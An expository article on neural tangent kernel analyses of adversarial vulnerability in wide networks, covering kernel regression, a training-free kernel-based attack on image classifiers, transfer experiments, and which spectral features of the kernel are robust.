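# Neural tangent kernel analyses of adversarial vulnerability in wide networks

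## What is the neural tangent kernel, and why use it to study adversarial examples?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how training a neural network on one of them changes the network's output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays fixed during training. A network with a fixed kernel makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older method whose predictions have an explicit formula. Adversarial examples are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause an otherwise accurate model to make a mistake. The NTK is useful for studying them because researchers can differentiate the formula to calculate how changes to the input affect the output.

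### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

A classifier $f$ receives an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates (such as the pixels of an image) and correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an input $\tilde x$ close to $x$ that $f$ misclassifies, even though it classifies $x$ correctly. "Close" means that the change from $x$ to $\tilde x$ is no larger than a budget ε in a chosen norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, every coordinate may change by up to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, ε bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few coordinates or spread it over all of them. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of summer-school lecture notes, gives the usual ℓ∞ budgets as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with pixel values between 0 and 1.

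A linear model shows why such small budgets can matter. If $f(x) = w^\top x$, then moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With weights of order one, this change is of order $\varepsilon d$, which is large for an image even when no single pixel changes visibly. An ℓ2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ changes the same model's output by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$, which is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

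The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the ℓ∞ recipe to any differentiable model by treating the loss $\mathcal L$ as linear near $x$:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step leaves the set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ of inputs within budget of the original $x$, a projection $\Pi$ brings it back:

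$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big[x^k + a\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f(x^k), y))\big].$$

For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest 40 steps of size 2/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. The definition includes the attack because researchers usually can't find the true worst case. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

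Sensitivity is the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input, scaled by the input's norm, $\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, and can be computed without running an attack. To first order, a change of ℓ2 length $r$ moves the output by at most $r\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, which is the sensitivity times the relative size of the change, $r/\|x\|$. In classification, whether the change flips the label also depends on how far $f(x)$ is from the decision boundary. In regression there is no label to flip, so the quantity of interest is how far the output moves within an attack radius $r$.

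### Kernel regression

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression makes a prediction for a new input $x$ by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ training points, $f(x) = \sum_i c_i K(x, x_i)$. Requiring $f(x_i) = y_i$ at every training point gives $n$ linear equations for the $n$ coefficients. The solution is $c = K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, where $X$ is the set of training inputs, $Y$ is the vector of their labels and $K(X,X)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of similarities among the inputs. The resulting function is called the minimum-norm interpolant because it has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, of all the functions the kernel can build that fit the labels exactly.

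Consider just two training points, labelled +1 and −1, each with similarity 1 to itself and similarity $k$ to the other. Solving the equations gives

$$f(x) = \frac{K(x,x_1) - K(x,x_2)}{1-k}.$$

The more similar the two points are under the kernel, the smaller the denominator and the more steeply the function must change to give them opposite labels. The kernel matrix also has $1-k$ as an eigenvalue, with an eigenvector that corresponds to the difference between the two points.

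### From a network to its kernel

A network $f(x;\theta)$ has $p$ weights θ and starts from random values $\theta_0$. The function it computes at that moment is the initial function, $f_0$. Expanding the network to first order in its weights gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but still a curved function of $x$, so the linearized network is a far richer model than a linear classifier. The $p$ gradient entries act as fixed features of the input. The NTK is the inner product of these features at two inputs:

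$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

When the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ are well aligned, a weight change that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. Training on $x'$ does not change the output at $x$, at least to first order, if the gradients are orthogonal. $\Theta_t$ is called the empirical NTK at time $t$ when it is computed from the current weights of a finite network.

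Now train on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, with learning rate η. The weights follow $d\theta_t/dt = -\eta\sum_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)\,(f_t(x_i)-y_i)$. Multiplying both sides by $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)^\top$ turns this into an equation for the output at any input:

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta\,\Theta_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big).$$

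So far this is exact at any width. It is also of limited use, because $\Theta_t$ changes along with the weights. If the kernel does stay constant, the equation becomes linear. The training errors then shrink as $e^{-\eta t\Theta(X,X)}(f_0(X)-Y)$, and integrating gives the output everywhere else:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t\Theta(X,X)}\big)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

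If the initial function is zero, what remains is the closed-form predictor on which most kernel analyses of adversarial examples rest:

$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t\Theta(X,X)}\big)\,Y.$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant for the kernel Θ. By time $t$, training has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so it learns large-eigenvalue directions first. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the first direction, which is almost a constant function, converges about 42 times faster than the second.

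### A two-layer case and the random features model

For small networks one can write the kernel down. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, work out the two-layer network $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\sigma(a_j^\top x)$, where $m$ is the width and σ the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero. With standard Gaussian starting weights and infinite width, the kernel is a sum of two terms that depend on the inputs only through their lengths and the angle φ between them:

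$$\Theta(x,x') = \underbrace{\frac{x^\top x'}{2\pi}(\pi-\varphi)}_{\text{hidden weights } a_j} + \underbrace{\frac{\|x\|\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big((\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi\big)}_{\text{output weights } b_j}.$$

For two inputs of length one, this similarity is 1 when they are identical, about 0.16 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Training only the output weights leaves just the second term, which gives the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. This model is exactly linear in its trained parameters, so it is a kernel method at any width. It has $p = m$ trained parameters, while the full network has $p = m(d+1)$, which makes it convenient for studying questions about parameter count. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats the NTK as a richer kernel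 than that of random features because it includes the directions in which hidden weights could move, but still as a theory of fixed features.

### What keeps the kernel constant

Width keeps the kernel nearly constant by spreading the change needed to fit the labels over many weights. In the two-layer network above, each weight has a gradient of order $1/\sqrt m$ and moves by about that much. Together, the $m$ small movements change the output by order one, enough to fit the labels, while each neuron stays close to where it began. The kernel is an average over neurons, so it hardly changes. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound for squared loss. If the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue and the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, the gap between the network and its linearization is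 of order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training, with high probability. The paper's experiments suggested that the kernel moves even less, by about $1/m$, and *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) proved a rate of that order for smooth activations.

Width is not the whole cause, however. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any differentiable model behaves like its linearization if its output starts near zero and a large factor α multiplies it. Their criterion for squared loss is that

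$$\kappa = \|f_0(X) - Y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

be small, where $D$ and $D^2$ are first and second derivatives in the weights at initialization. Scaling the output by α multiplies the numerator's curvature by α and the denominator by α², so κ falls as 1/α. The model can then reach the labels before its slopes have had time to change. They named this lazy training, and "lazy regime" and "kernel regime" are two names for the same thing. In a two-layer network, the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum sends κ to zero as the width grows. The factor $1/m$ does not, and the neurons of an equally wide network then keep moving.

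The choice of loss also matters. Adversarial examples are mostly studied in classification, where the standard loss is cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never settle. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that under cross-entropy the empirical NTK of a finite network eventually departs from its infinite-width limit, however wide the network, if training runs long enough. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore a nearly constant kernel: adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values, or softening the labels so that every class has some positive probability. A simpler option is to fit labels of ±1 with squared loss and take the sign of the output as the class, in which case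 the closed form above applies unchanged.

### The initial function

A wide network does not start at zero. With standard scaling $f_0$ is a random function of order one, and training to convergence does not remove it. What survives is

$$f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X),$$

which is zero at every training point and generally nonzero everywhere else. Averaging over many random initializations cancels it. For a single network, one can subtract $f_0$ from the output, or build the network as the difference of two copies with identical starting weights. All of these are common and, for predicting test accuracy, often harmless. For adversarial examples more care is needed, because the leftover term has an input gradient of its own. A theorem about the network with $f_0$ and a theorem about the network without it concern different functions.

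### What the approximation buys, and what it leaves out

Differentiating the closed form in $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t\Theta(X,X)}\big)\,Y.$$

This is the vector that FGSM uses, and its length gives the sensitivity. In an ordinary trained network, the effects of architecture, data and training time on this gradient are hard to separate because they are spread across millions of weights. In the formula, the architecture enters through Θ, the labels through $Y$ and the training time through the exponential. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the formula to compute attacks on a network without training it. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the general strategy is to find a kernel version of a hard problem about networks, solve it, transfer the answer back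 "and hope it works".

This is only a hope because the kernel regime leaves out feature learning, in which the weights, and the kernel with them, change substantially to fit the data. For example, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 100-dimensional inputs labelled by a small network with three hidden neurons. The test error stayed near zero at large widths under the $1/m$ scaling, but under the lazy $1/\sqrt m$ scaling the networks generalized poorly, and did worse as the width grew.

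The loss of accuracy from lazy training is harder to determine on real images. In the same work, a widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. But the lazy networks also fitted only 61% and 55% of their training data, which suggests badly conditioned optimization as well as missing features, and other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the same task. Huang and Yau cite a much smaller gap, 5 to 6%, between convolutional networks and their exact infinite-width kernels, and think changes in the kernel during training probably explain it. Lee and colleagues found that a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer tracked its linearization closely on the full CIFAR-10 training set. So some large networks do train in the kernel regime, though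 most networks tuned for accuracy do not.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to a strict division between lazy networks and networks that learn features because, as width grows, the change in each hidden neuron vanishes but the combined change across the layer does not. Jacot and colleagues had already noted this combined change, and it is compatible with the closed form, which requires a constant kernel but allows individual neurons to change. A more serious problem for applications is that increasing the width does not bring every architecture into the kernel regime. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that for a simplified version of attention, the central operation of transformer models, the distance from the NTK limit increased with width.

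## How can an attack be computed before the network is trained?

In the kernel regime, the input gradient of a trained network depends on the architecture, the training data and the training time, but not on the trained weights. Anyone with that information can therefore compute an adversarial perturbation before training begins. Tsilivis and Kempe derived an explicit attack this way and tested it on wide two-layer networks.

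### Deriving the attack

FGSM needs a loss to increase. The choice of loss is not obvious here, because kernel regression fits labels of ±1 with squared error while adversarial examples concern classification. Tsilivis and Kempe treat the kernel's output as the raw score of a classifier. They pass it through the sigmoid $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns any number into a probability, and interpret $s(f_t(x))$ as the probability of class +1. Let $\hat y = (y+1)/2$, which is 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. The cross-entropy loss is then

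$$\mathcal L = -\hat y \log s(f_t(x)) - (1-\hat y)\log\big(1 - s(f_t(x))\big).$$

The derivative of the sigmoid is $s(1-s)$, so most terms cancel when one differentiates the loss with respect to the input:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal L = \big(s(f_t(x)) - \hat y\big)\,\nabla_x f_t(x).$$

The factor in brackets is a single number. Since $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the factor is negative when $y=+1$ and positive when $y=-1$. FGSM uses only the sign of each coordinate, so the size of the factor doesn't matter, and the attack is

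$$\tilde x = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big),$$

where $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ is the gradient of the closed-form predictor, given in the previous section. Every pixel moves by the full budget, in whichever direction lowers the output for an input of class +1 or raises it for an input of class −1. To first order, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget moves the output further towards the wrong class.

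The squared error used in training would be a poor choice for the attack. Its gradient is proportional to $(f_t(x)-y)\nabla_x f_t(x)$, which reverses direction when the output overshoots the label. If an image of class +1 has an output of 1.3, a step that increases the squared error pushes the output higher, away from the decision boundary. Cross-entropy avoids this because it always falls as $y f_t(x)$ grows. Any other smooth loss that strictly decreases in $y f_t(x)$ gives the same one-step attack.

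With more than two classes, the kernel predictor has one output $f_{t,r}$ for each class $r$, fitted to labels that are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities $q_r = e^{f_{t,r}(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_{t,j}(x)}$, and the attack becomes

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_r q_r \nabla_x f_{t,r}(x) - \nabla_x f_{t,y}(x)\Big).$$

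Here the probabilities do matter, because they determine how much weight the step gives to each wrong class. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive a version that doesn't use the loss. It finds the wrong class $r$ for which $\|\nabla_x f_{t,r}(x) - \nabla_x f_{t,y}(x)\|_1$ is largest, which is the class whose output can increase fastest relative to the correct class's output. It then moves the input along the signs of that gradient difference. They saw little difference between the approaches in practice.

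### What the attacker has to know

To evaluate the formula, an attacker needs:

- the architecture, including the activation function, which layers train and how the weights start, since these determine Θ;
- the training inputs and their labels;
- the learning rate multiplied by the training time, unless the network trains to convergence.

The attacker does not need the network's weights, answers to queries or a trained substitute. White-box attacks such as FGSM and PGD normally differentiate the target network, which requires its weights. Black-box attacks do not need the weights, but they query the target, either to estimate its gradient or to train a substitute network and attack that. Tsilivis and Kempe describe their method as a "training free" substitution attack, in which the kernel replaces the substitute network. The attacker also does not need the test image's correct label, because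 the sign of $f_t(x)$ predicts the network's answer and the attacker can push the output towards the opposite sign.

Most of the calculation is the same for every test image. The attacker solves once for the coefficients $c_t = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}(I - e^{-\eta t\Theta(X,X)})Y$, then uses them to weight and sum the kernel gradients $\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i)$ for each test image. Simple architectures have a kernel formula that one can differentiate by hand. For others, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest averaging the empirical NTK over a few random initializations and using automatic differentiation.

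The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the training set. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, the kernel matrix has 100 million entries, and attacking one image requires about 31 million kernel derivatives. With a million training images, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, had already used the closed-form predictor to alter training images slightly so that networks trained on them would generalize badly. On CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy on clean test images from 92% to 33%. The attack of Tsilivis and Kempe changes test images rather than training images.

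### A worked example with two training points

The two-layer ReLU network in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments trains only its hidden weights. Its kernel is therefore just the hidden-weight term of the two-layer kernel in the previous section:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \Big(\frac12 - \frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\Big)\,x^\top x',$$

where φ is the angle between the inputs. Suppose the training set consists of the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, 1) with label −1. Each point has similarity 1/2 to itself. The points are at right angles, so their similarity to each other is 0. The kernel matrix is half the identity matrix, its inverse is twice the identity, and the fully trained predictor is

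$$f(x) = 2\,\Theta\big(x,(1,0)\big) - 2\,\Theta\big(x,(0,1)\big).$$

Write the test input as $x = (u,v)$, with both coordinates positive, and let ψ be its angle from (1, 0). Then

$$f(x) = \Big(1-\frac{\psi}{\pi}\Big)u - \Big(\frac12+\frac{\psi}{\pi}\Big)v.$$

For an input of length 1 at 30 degrees, $u = 0.866$, $v = 0.5$ and $\psi = \pi/6$. The output is $0.833 \times 0.866 - 0.667 \times 0.5 \approx 0.388$, so the predictor assigns the input to class +1.

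Changing an input coordinate affects the output directly, through the factors multiplying $u$ and $v$, and indirectly, by rotating the input and so changing ψ. The direct effect contributes (0.833, −0.667) to the gradient, and the rotation contributes $\frac{u+v}{\pi}(v, -u)$, or (0.217, −0.377). The full gradient is the sum of the two, about (1.05, −1.04).

The attack subtracts ε times the signs of this gradient, giving $\tilde x = (0.866 - \varepsilon,\; 0.5 + \varepsilon)$. To first order, the output falls by 2.094 per unit of ε, so it should reach zero at $\varepsilon = 0.3884/2.094 \approx 0.185$. The training points are mirror images across the line $u = v$, so that line must be the decision boundary. The attacked input reaches it when $0.866 - \varepsilon = 0.5 + \varepsilon$, which gives the exact solution, $\varepsilon \approx 0.183$. The linear estimate is slightly too high because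 the output falls a little faster near the boundary.

Stopping training early would not change the attack in this example. Both eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are 1/2, so at time $t$ the output and its gradient are both $1 - e^{-\eta t/2}$ times their final values. The budget needed to flip the label therefore stays the same. On real data the eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude, so the attack direction changes during training, and one can split it into a part for each eigenvector.

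A budget of 0.183 is large for an input of length 1. Much smaller budgets suffice for images, as in the linear model of the previous section. To first order, the budget needed to flip a label is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_1$, where the denominator is a sum over all $d$ coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with an output of 1, a budget of 8/255 is enough if the gradient's entries average 0.011 in absolute value.

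### The transfer experiment

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether attacks computed from the kernel also fool finite networks. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons to recognize the ten MNIST digits or to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They drew the initial hidden weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.01 and fixed the output weights at random values of ±1. They minimized squared error by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100,000 epochs, and repeated the training from three random starts for each dataset.

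During training, they measured the cosine similarity between the network's loss gradient and the kernel's, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when the gradients are perpendicular. They also measured the network's robust accuracy under FGSM, computed from its own gradients, and under the kernel attack.

| | MNIST, ten digits | CIFAR-10, car or plane |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
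| Cosine similarity of gradients during training | about 0.70 to 1.00 | about 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Robust accuracy under either attack | below 2% throughout | up to about 60% early on, falling to 0% |

These are close matches, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. If the entries of the two gradients behave like pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with equal variance, then a step along the signs of the kernel's gradient changes the network's output by as much as FGSM does, multiplied by the cosine similarity. By this rough estimate, the kernel attack would be 86% to 96% as strong as FGSM on the car-or-plane task, which fits the similar drops in accuracy that Tsilivis and Kempe observed.

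The CIFAR-10 car-or-plane result is better evidence than the MNIST result. At a budget of 0.3, the MNIST networks fail on almost every digit from the first measurement, so even a much weaker attack might have looked equally successful. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy started well above zero and declined over training, which left more room for a difference between attacks to appear, and accuracy under the kernel attack followed the same decline. However, FGSM takes only one step. PGD would probably have found more errors early in training, so the early accuracies may overstate the networks' robustness.

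Networks with different random initializations had very similar gradients, all close to the kernel's. Tsilivis and Kempe think this may explain transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Wide networks with the same architecture and training data share a kernel, so they should share its weaknesses. They suggest the explanation might extend to networks of different depths, because the kernel of a deep fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel for a network with one fewer layer.

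Two choices in the experiment made agreement easier to obtain. The first was to subtract the initial function from the network's output before measuring gradients, since the closed form leaves it out. Someone using the network would normally keep it, and an attacker without the weights cannot know its gradient. The effect was probably small here because, with ReLU neurons, starting the hidden weights at a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1 makes the initial function 100 times smaller and leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. It could matter more in networks with larger starting weights. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, showed that badly scaled random initialization can worsen robustness in lazy training.

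Tsilivis and Kempe's second choice was to align the time scales by hand. They matched epoch 1,000 of the network's training to a point in the kernel's training, then assumed that the two advance in proportion, as the theory predicts. An attacker who works before training has no network to align with, and would have to calculate the time from the learning rate and number of steps or assume convergence. A wrong guess can make the attack much less effective, at least when it targets training data. In one of Yuan and Wu's MNIST tests, changes computed for an early training time reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 96% to 12%, while changes computed for a fully converged kernel reduced it only to 92%.

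### Deeper networks and networks that learn features

The transfer experiment covers networks with one hidden layer, two small tasks and an attacker who has the exact training set. Tsilivis and Kempe say that the comparison with white-box attacks needs in-depth study across architectures, kernels and datasets. They did not test an attacker who has only similar data. This matters in practice because a company may keep its training data private while letting anyone query its model. An ordinary black-box attack would then be easier to carry out.

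There has been little direct follow-up. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) survey work on Yuan and Wu's method in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, and count Tsilivis and Kempe's attack as the only other prevailing attack based on the NTK. They write that both attacks can fool types of model other than the one used to derive them, and suggest that the kernel may be the reason. For Tsilivis and Kempe's attack, which alters test images, this claim goes beyond the transfer experiment, in which the kernel and the network always had the same architecture. Yuan and Wu's targets did include two deep convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. But their attack alters training images, which changes what a network learns, so its success on deep networks is only indirect evidence that the kernel can be used to predict which changes to a test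 image will fool such a network.

The attack will probably also weaken on networks that learn features, because it uses the kernel at initialization. Loo, Hasani and colleagues found in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* that practical networks learn a new kernel within the first few epochs. An attacker could instead use the empirical NTK from the end of training, but calculating it requires the trained weights, and an attacker who has those can run FGSM or PGD directly on the network.

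A kernel that classifies as accurately as a network can still be a poor substitute for it when computing an attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared networks with classifiers built on standard kernels, mainly the Gaussian and Laplacian, which depend on the distance between two inputs and do not come from a network architecture. Under attack, the kernel classifiers kept more of their accuracy than normally trained networks, by 40 percentage points in some multiclass cases, although accuracy on unchanged images was nearly equal. They also tried black-box attacks to check whether uninformative gradients were making the kernels look robust. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they searched for the smallest successful change to each of 388 test images that all the models classified correctly. For most of these images,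 a Laplacian kernel classifier required a larger change than a fully connected network did. An attacker who used such a kernel in place of the network's own NTK would therefore tend to overestimate the size of the change needed to fool the network.

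## Which parts of the kernel's spectrum are robust?

The attack in the previous section follows the gradient of the whole kernel predictor. That gradient is a sum of $n$ parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Tsilivis and Kempe separated the parts and found that the most robust ones tend to have the largest eigenvalues. They were following up a hypothesis that adversarial examples for ordinary networks exploit patterns in the data that really help predict the label.

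### The feature hypothesis

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $h$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y\,h(x)] > 0$. It is also robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

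$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,h(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Training for accuracy alone rewards any useful feature, robust or not. The hypothesis is that networks therefore come to rely on useful features that an attacker can reverse.

A test of this on CIFAR-10 changed each training image slightly (by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm) so that a normally trained network would assign it to a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when the new label was always the class after the true one in a fixed order, compared with 10% for guessing.

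The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. With random classes, the perturbations may carry a little robust information about the new label, which would help on the test set. With the fixed order, a network that relied on the visible content of the images would learn the wrong answers for the test set and do worse than guessing. This is roughly what happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, and accuracy on ordinary test images was 5.8%.

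They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to preserve only what an adversarially trained network represents in its last hidden layer, then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 21.9% or 29.4%, depending on how they started the reconstruction. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0%, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. The gain may depend on the details of training. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network on a robust version of CIFAR-10 made by this method and measured only 9.6% robust accuracy at the same budget.

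Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not come from useful features, citing a construction by Nakkiran. Their experiments do not show what the features are, because they manipulate features only indirectly, by using trained networks to alter images. In the kernel regime, however, one can write the features down directly.

### Splitting the predictor

The kernel matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $v_i$, so $\Theta(X,X) = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top$. Substituting this into the fully trained predictor $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$ gives

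$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^\top Y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each $f^{(i)}$ as a feature. The number $v_i^\top Y$ measures how much of the label vector lies along the eigenvector $v_i$, and $\Theta(x,X)v_i$ extends that eigenvector from the training points to a new input $x$. On the training points, $f^{(i)}$ equals $v_i v_i^\top Y$, the component of the labels along $v_i$.

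A large eigenvalue does not make a feature useful. In the earlier example of two training points with similarity $k$, the eigenvalues are $1+k$ for the sum of the points and $1-k$ for their difference. The labels are +1 and −1, so they have no component along the sum. The feature with the larger eigenvalue is therefore zero everywhere, and the whole prediction comes from the other feature.

The input gradient splits in the same way, $\nabla_x f = \sum_i \nabla_x f^{(i)}$. For the cross-entropy loss used in the attack, with $s$ the sigmoid and $\hat y = (y+1)/2$,

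$$\nabla_x \mathcal L(f(x),y) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \nabla_x \mathcal L(f^{(i)}(x),y), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{s(f(x))-\hat y}{s(f^{(i)}(x))-\hat y}.$$

The numerator and denominator of $\alpha_i$ always have the same sign, so every weight is positive. However, FGSM takes signs after summing the gradients. A pixel may therefore move in a direction that helps some features predict the label while hurting others more, and the attack on the whole predictor is not the sum of the attacks on its features.

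### Measuring usefulness and robustness

Tsilivis and Kempe test each feature as a classifier in its own right, using accuracy instead of correlation. For two classes, a feature $h$ has usefulness ρ and robustness γ, where

$$\rho = \Pr\big[\mathrm{sign}\,h(x) = y\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{sign}\,h(x+\delta) = y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A feature counts as useful if ρ exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and as robust if γ is clearly above zero. The robustness standard is lenient, since on balanced data a constant function meets it with γ = 0.5 even though its output carries no information about the label. One therefore has to consider ρ and γ together.

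They computed features for the exact kernels of five fully connected and two convolutional architectures of different depths, using 10,000 training images from MNIST and 10,000 from the car-or-plane task in CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's usefulness on held-out images and estimated its robustness by running FGSM on that feature alone. They plotted usefulness against robustness for the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues.

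In both datasets, the features at the very top of the spectrum tended to be robust. But even among the 100 plotted features, which make up only the top 1% of the spectrum, many were useful but not robust. FGSM can miss successful attacks, so the true number of robust features may be smaller.

Tsilivis and Kempe also visualized the input gradients of individual features. For an image of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth, horizontal edges. Useful features that were not robust looked like random noise.

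The first five features looked similar for all seven kernels. This is unsurprising among the fully connected kernels, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite a proof that fully connected networks of any depth are essentially the same learning method in the kernel regime. The similarity between fully connected and convolutional kernels is more informative because it suggests that the top features depend heavily on the data, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between architectures.

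### Why robust features come first in training

In the kernel regime, training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. Written in terms of features, the predictor at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,f^{(i)}(x).$$

A feature reaches half its final size at $t = \ln 2/(\eta\lambda_i)$, so one with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long. If robust features have the largest eigenvalues, they dominate early in training, and useful but fragile features are learned later. Tsilivis and Kempe use this to explain why networks trade robustness for accuracy during training. The explanation is consistent with the decline in robust accuracy in their transfer experiment. Stopping early leaves the later features mostly unfitted, which also matters when some labels are wrong.

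The order of learning depends only on the eigenvalues, but robustness also depends on the labels. Singh and colleagues analysed gradient descent for a linear model on fixed features and found the same order of learning. They add that the directions learned first are robust only if they align with the true signal.

### The link with frequency

Tsilivis and Kempe associate robust features with low-frequency functions. Frequency here means how quickly a function's output varies as its input changes, not how fine the patterns within an image are. They do not test the association, but one can calculate it exactly in an idealized case.

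Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The kernel of a fully connected network then depends only on the angle between two inputs, and its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's version of sines and cosines. Each harmonic has a degree $k$ that acts as its frequency. Harmonics of degree 0 are constant, those of degree 1 are linear and those of degree 2 are quadratic.

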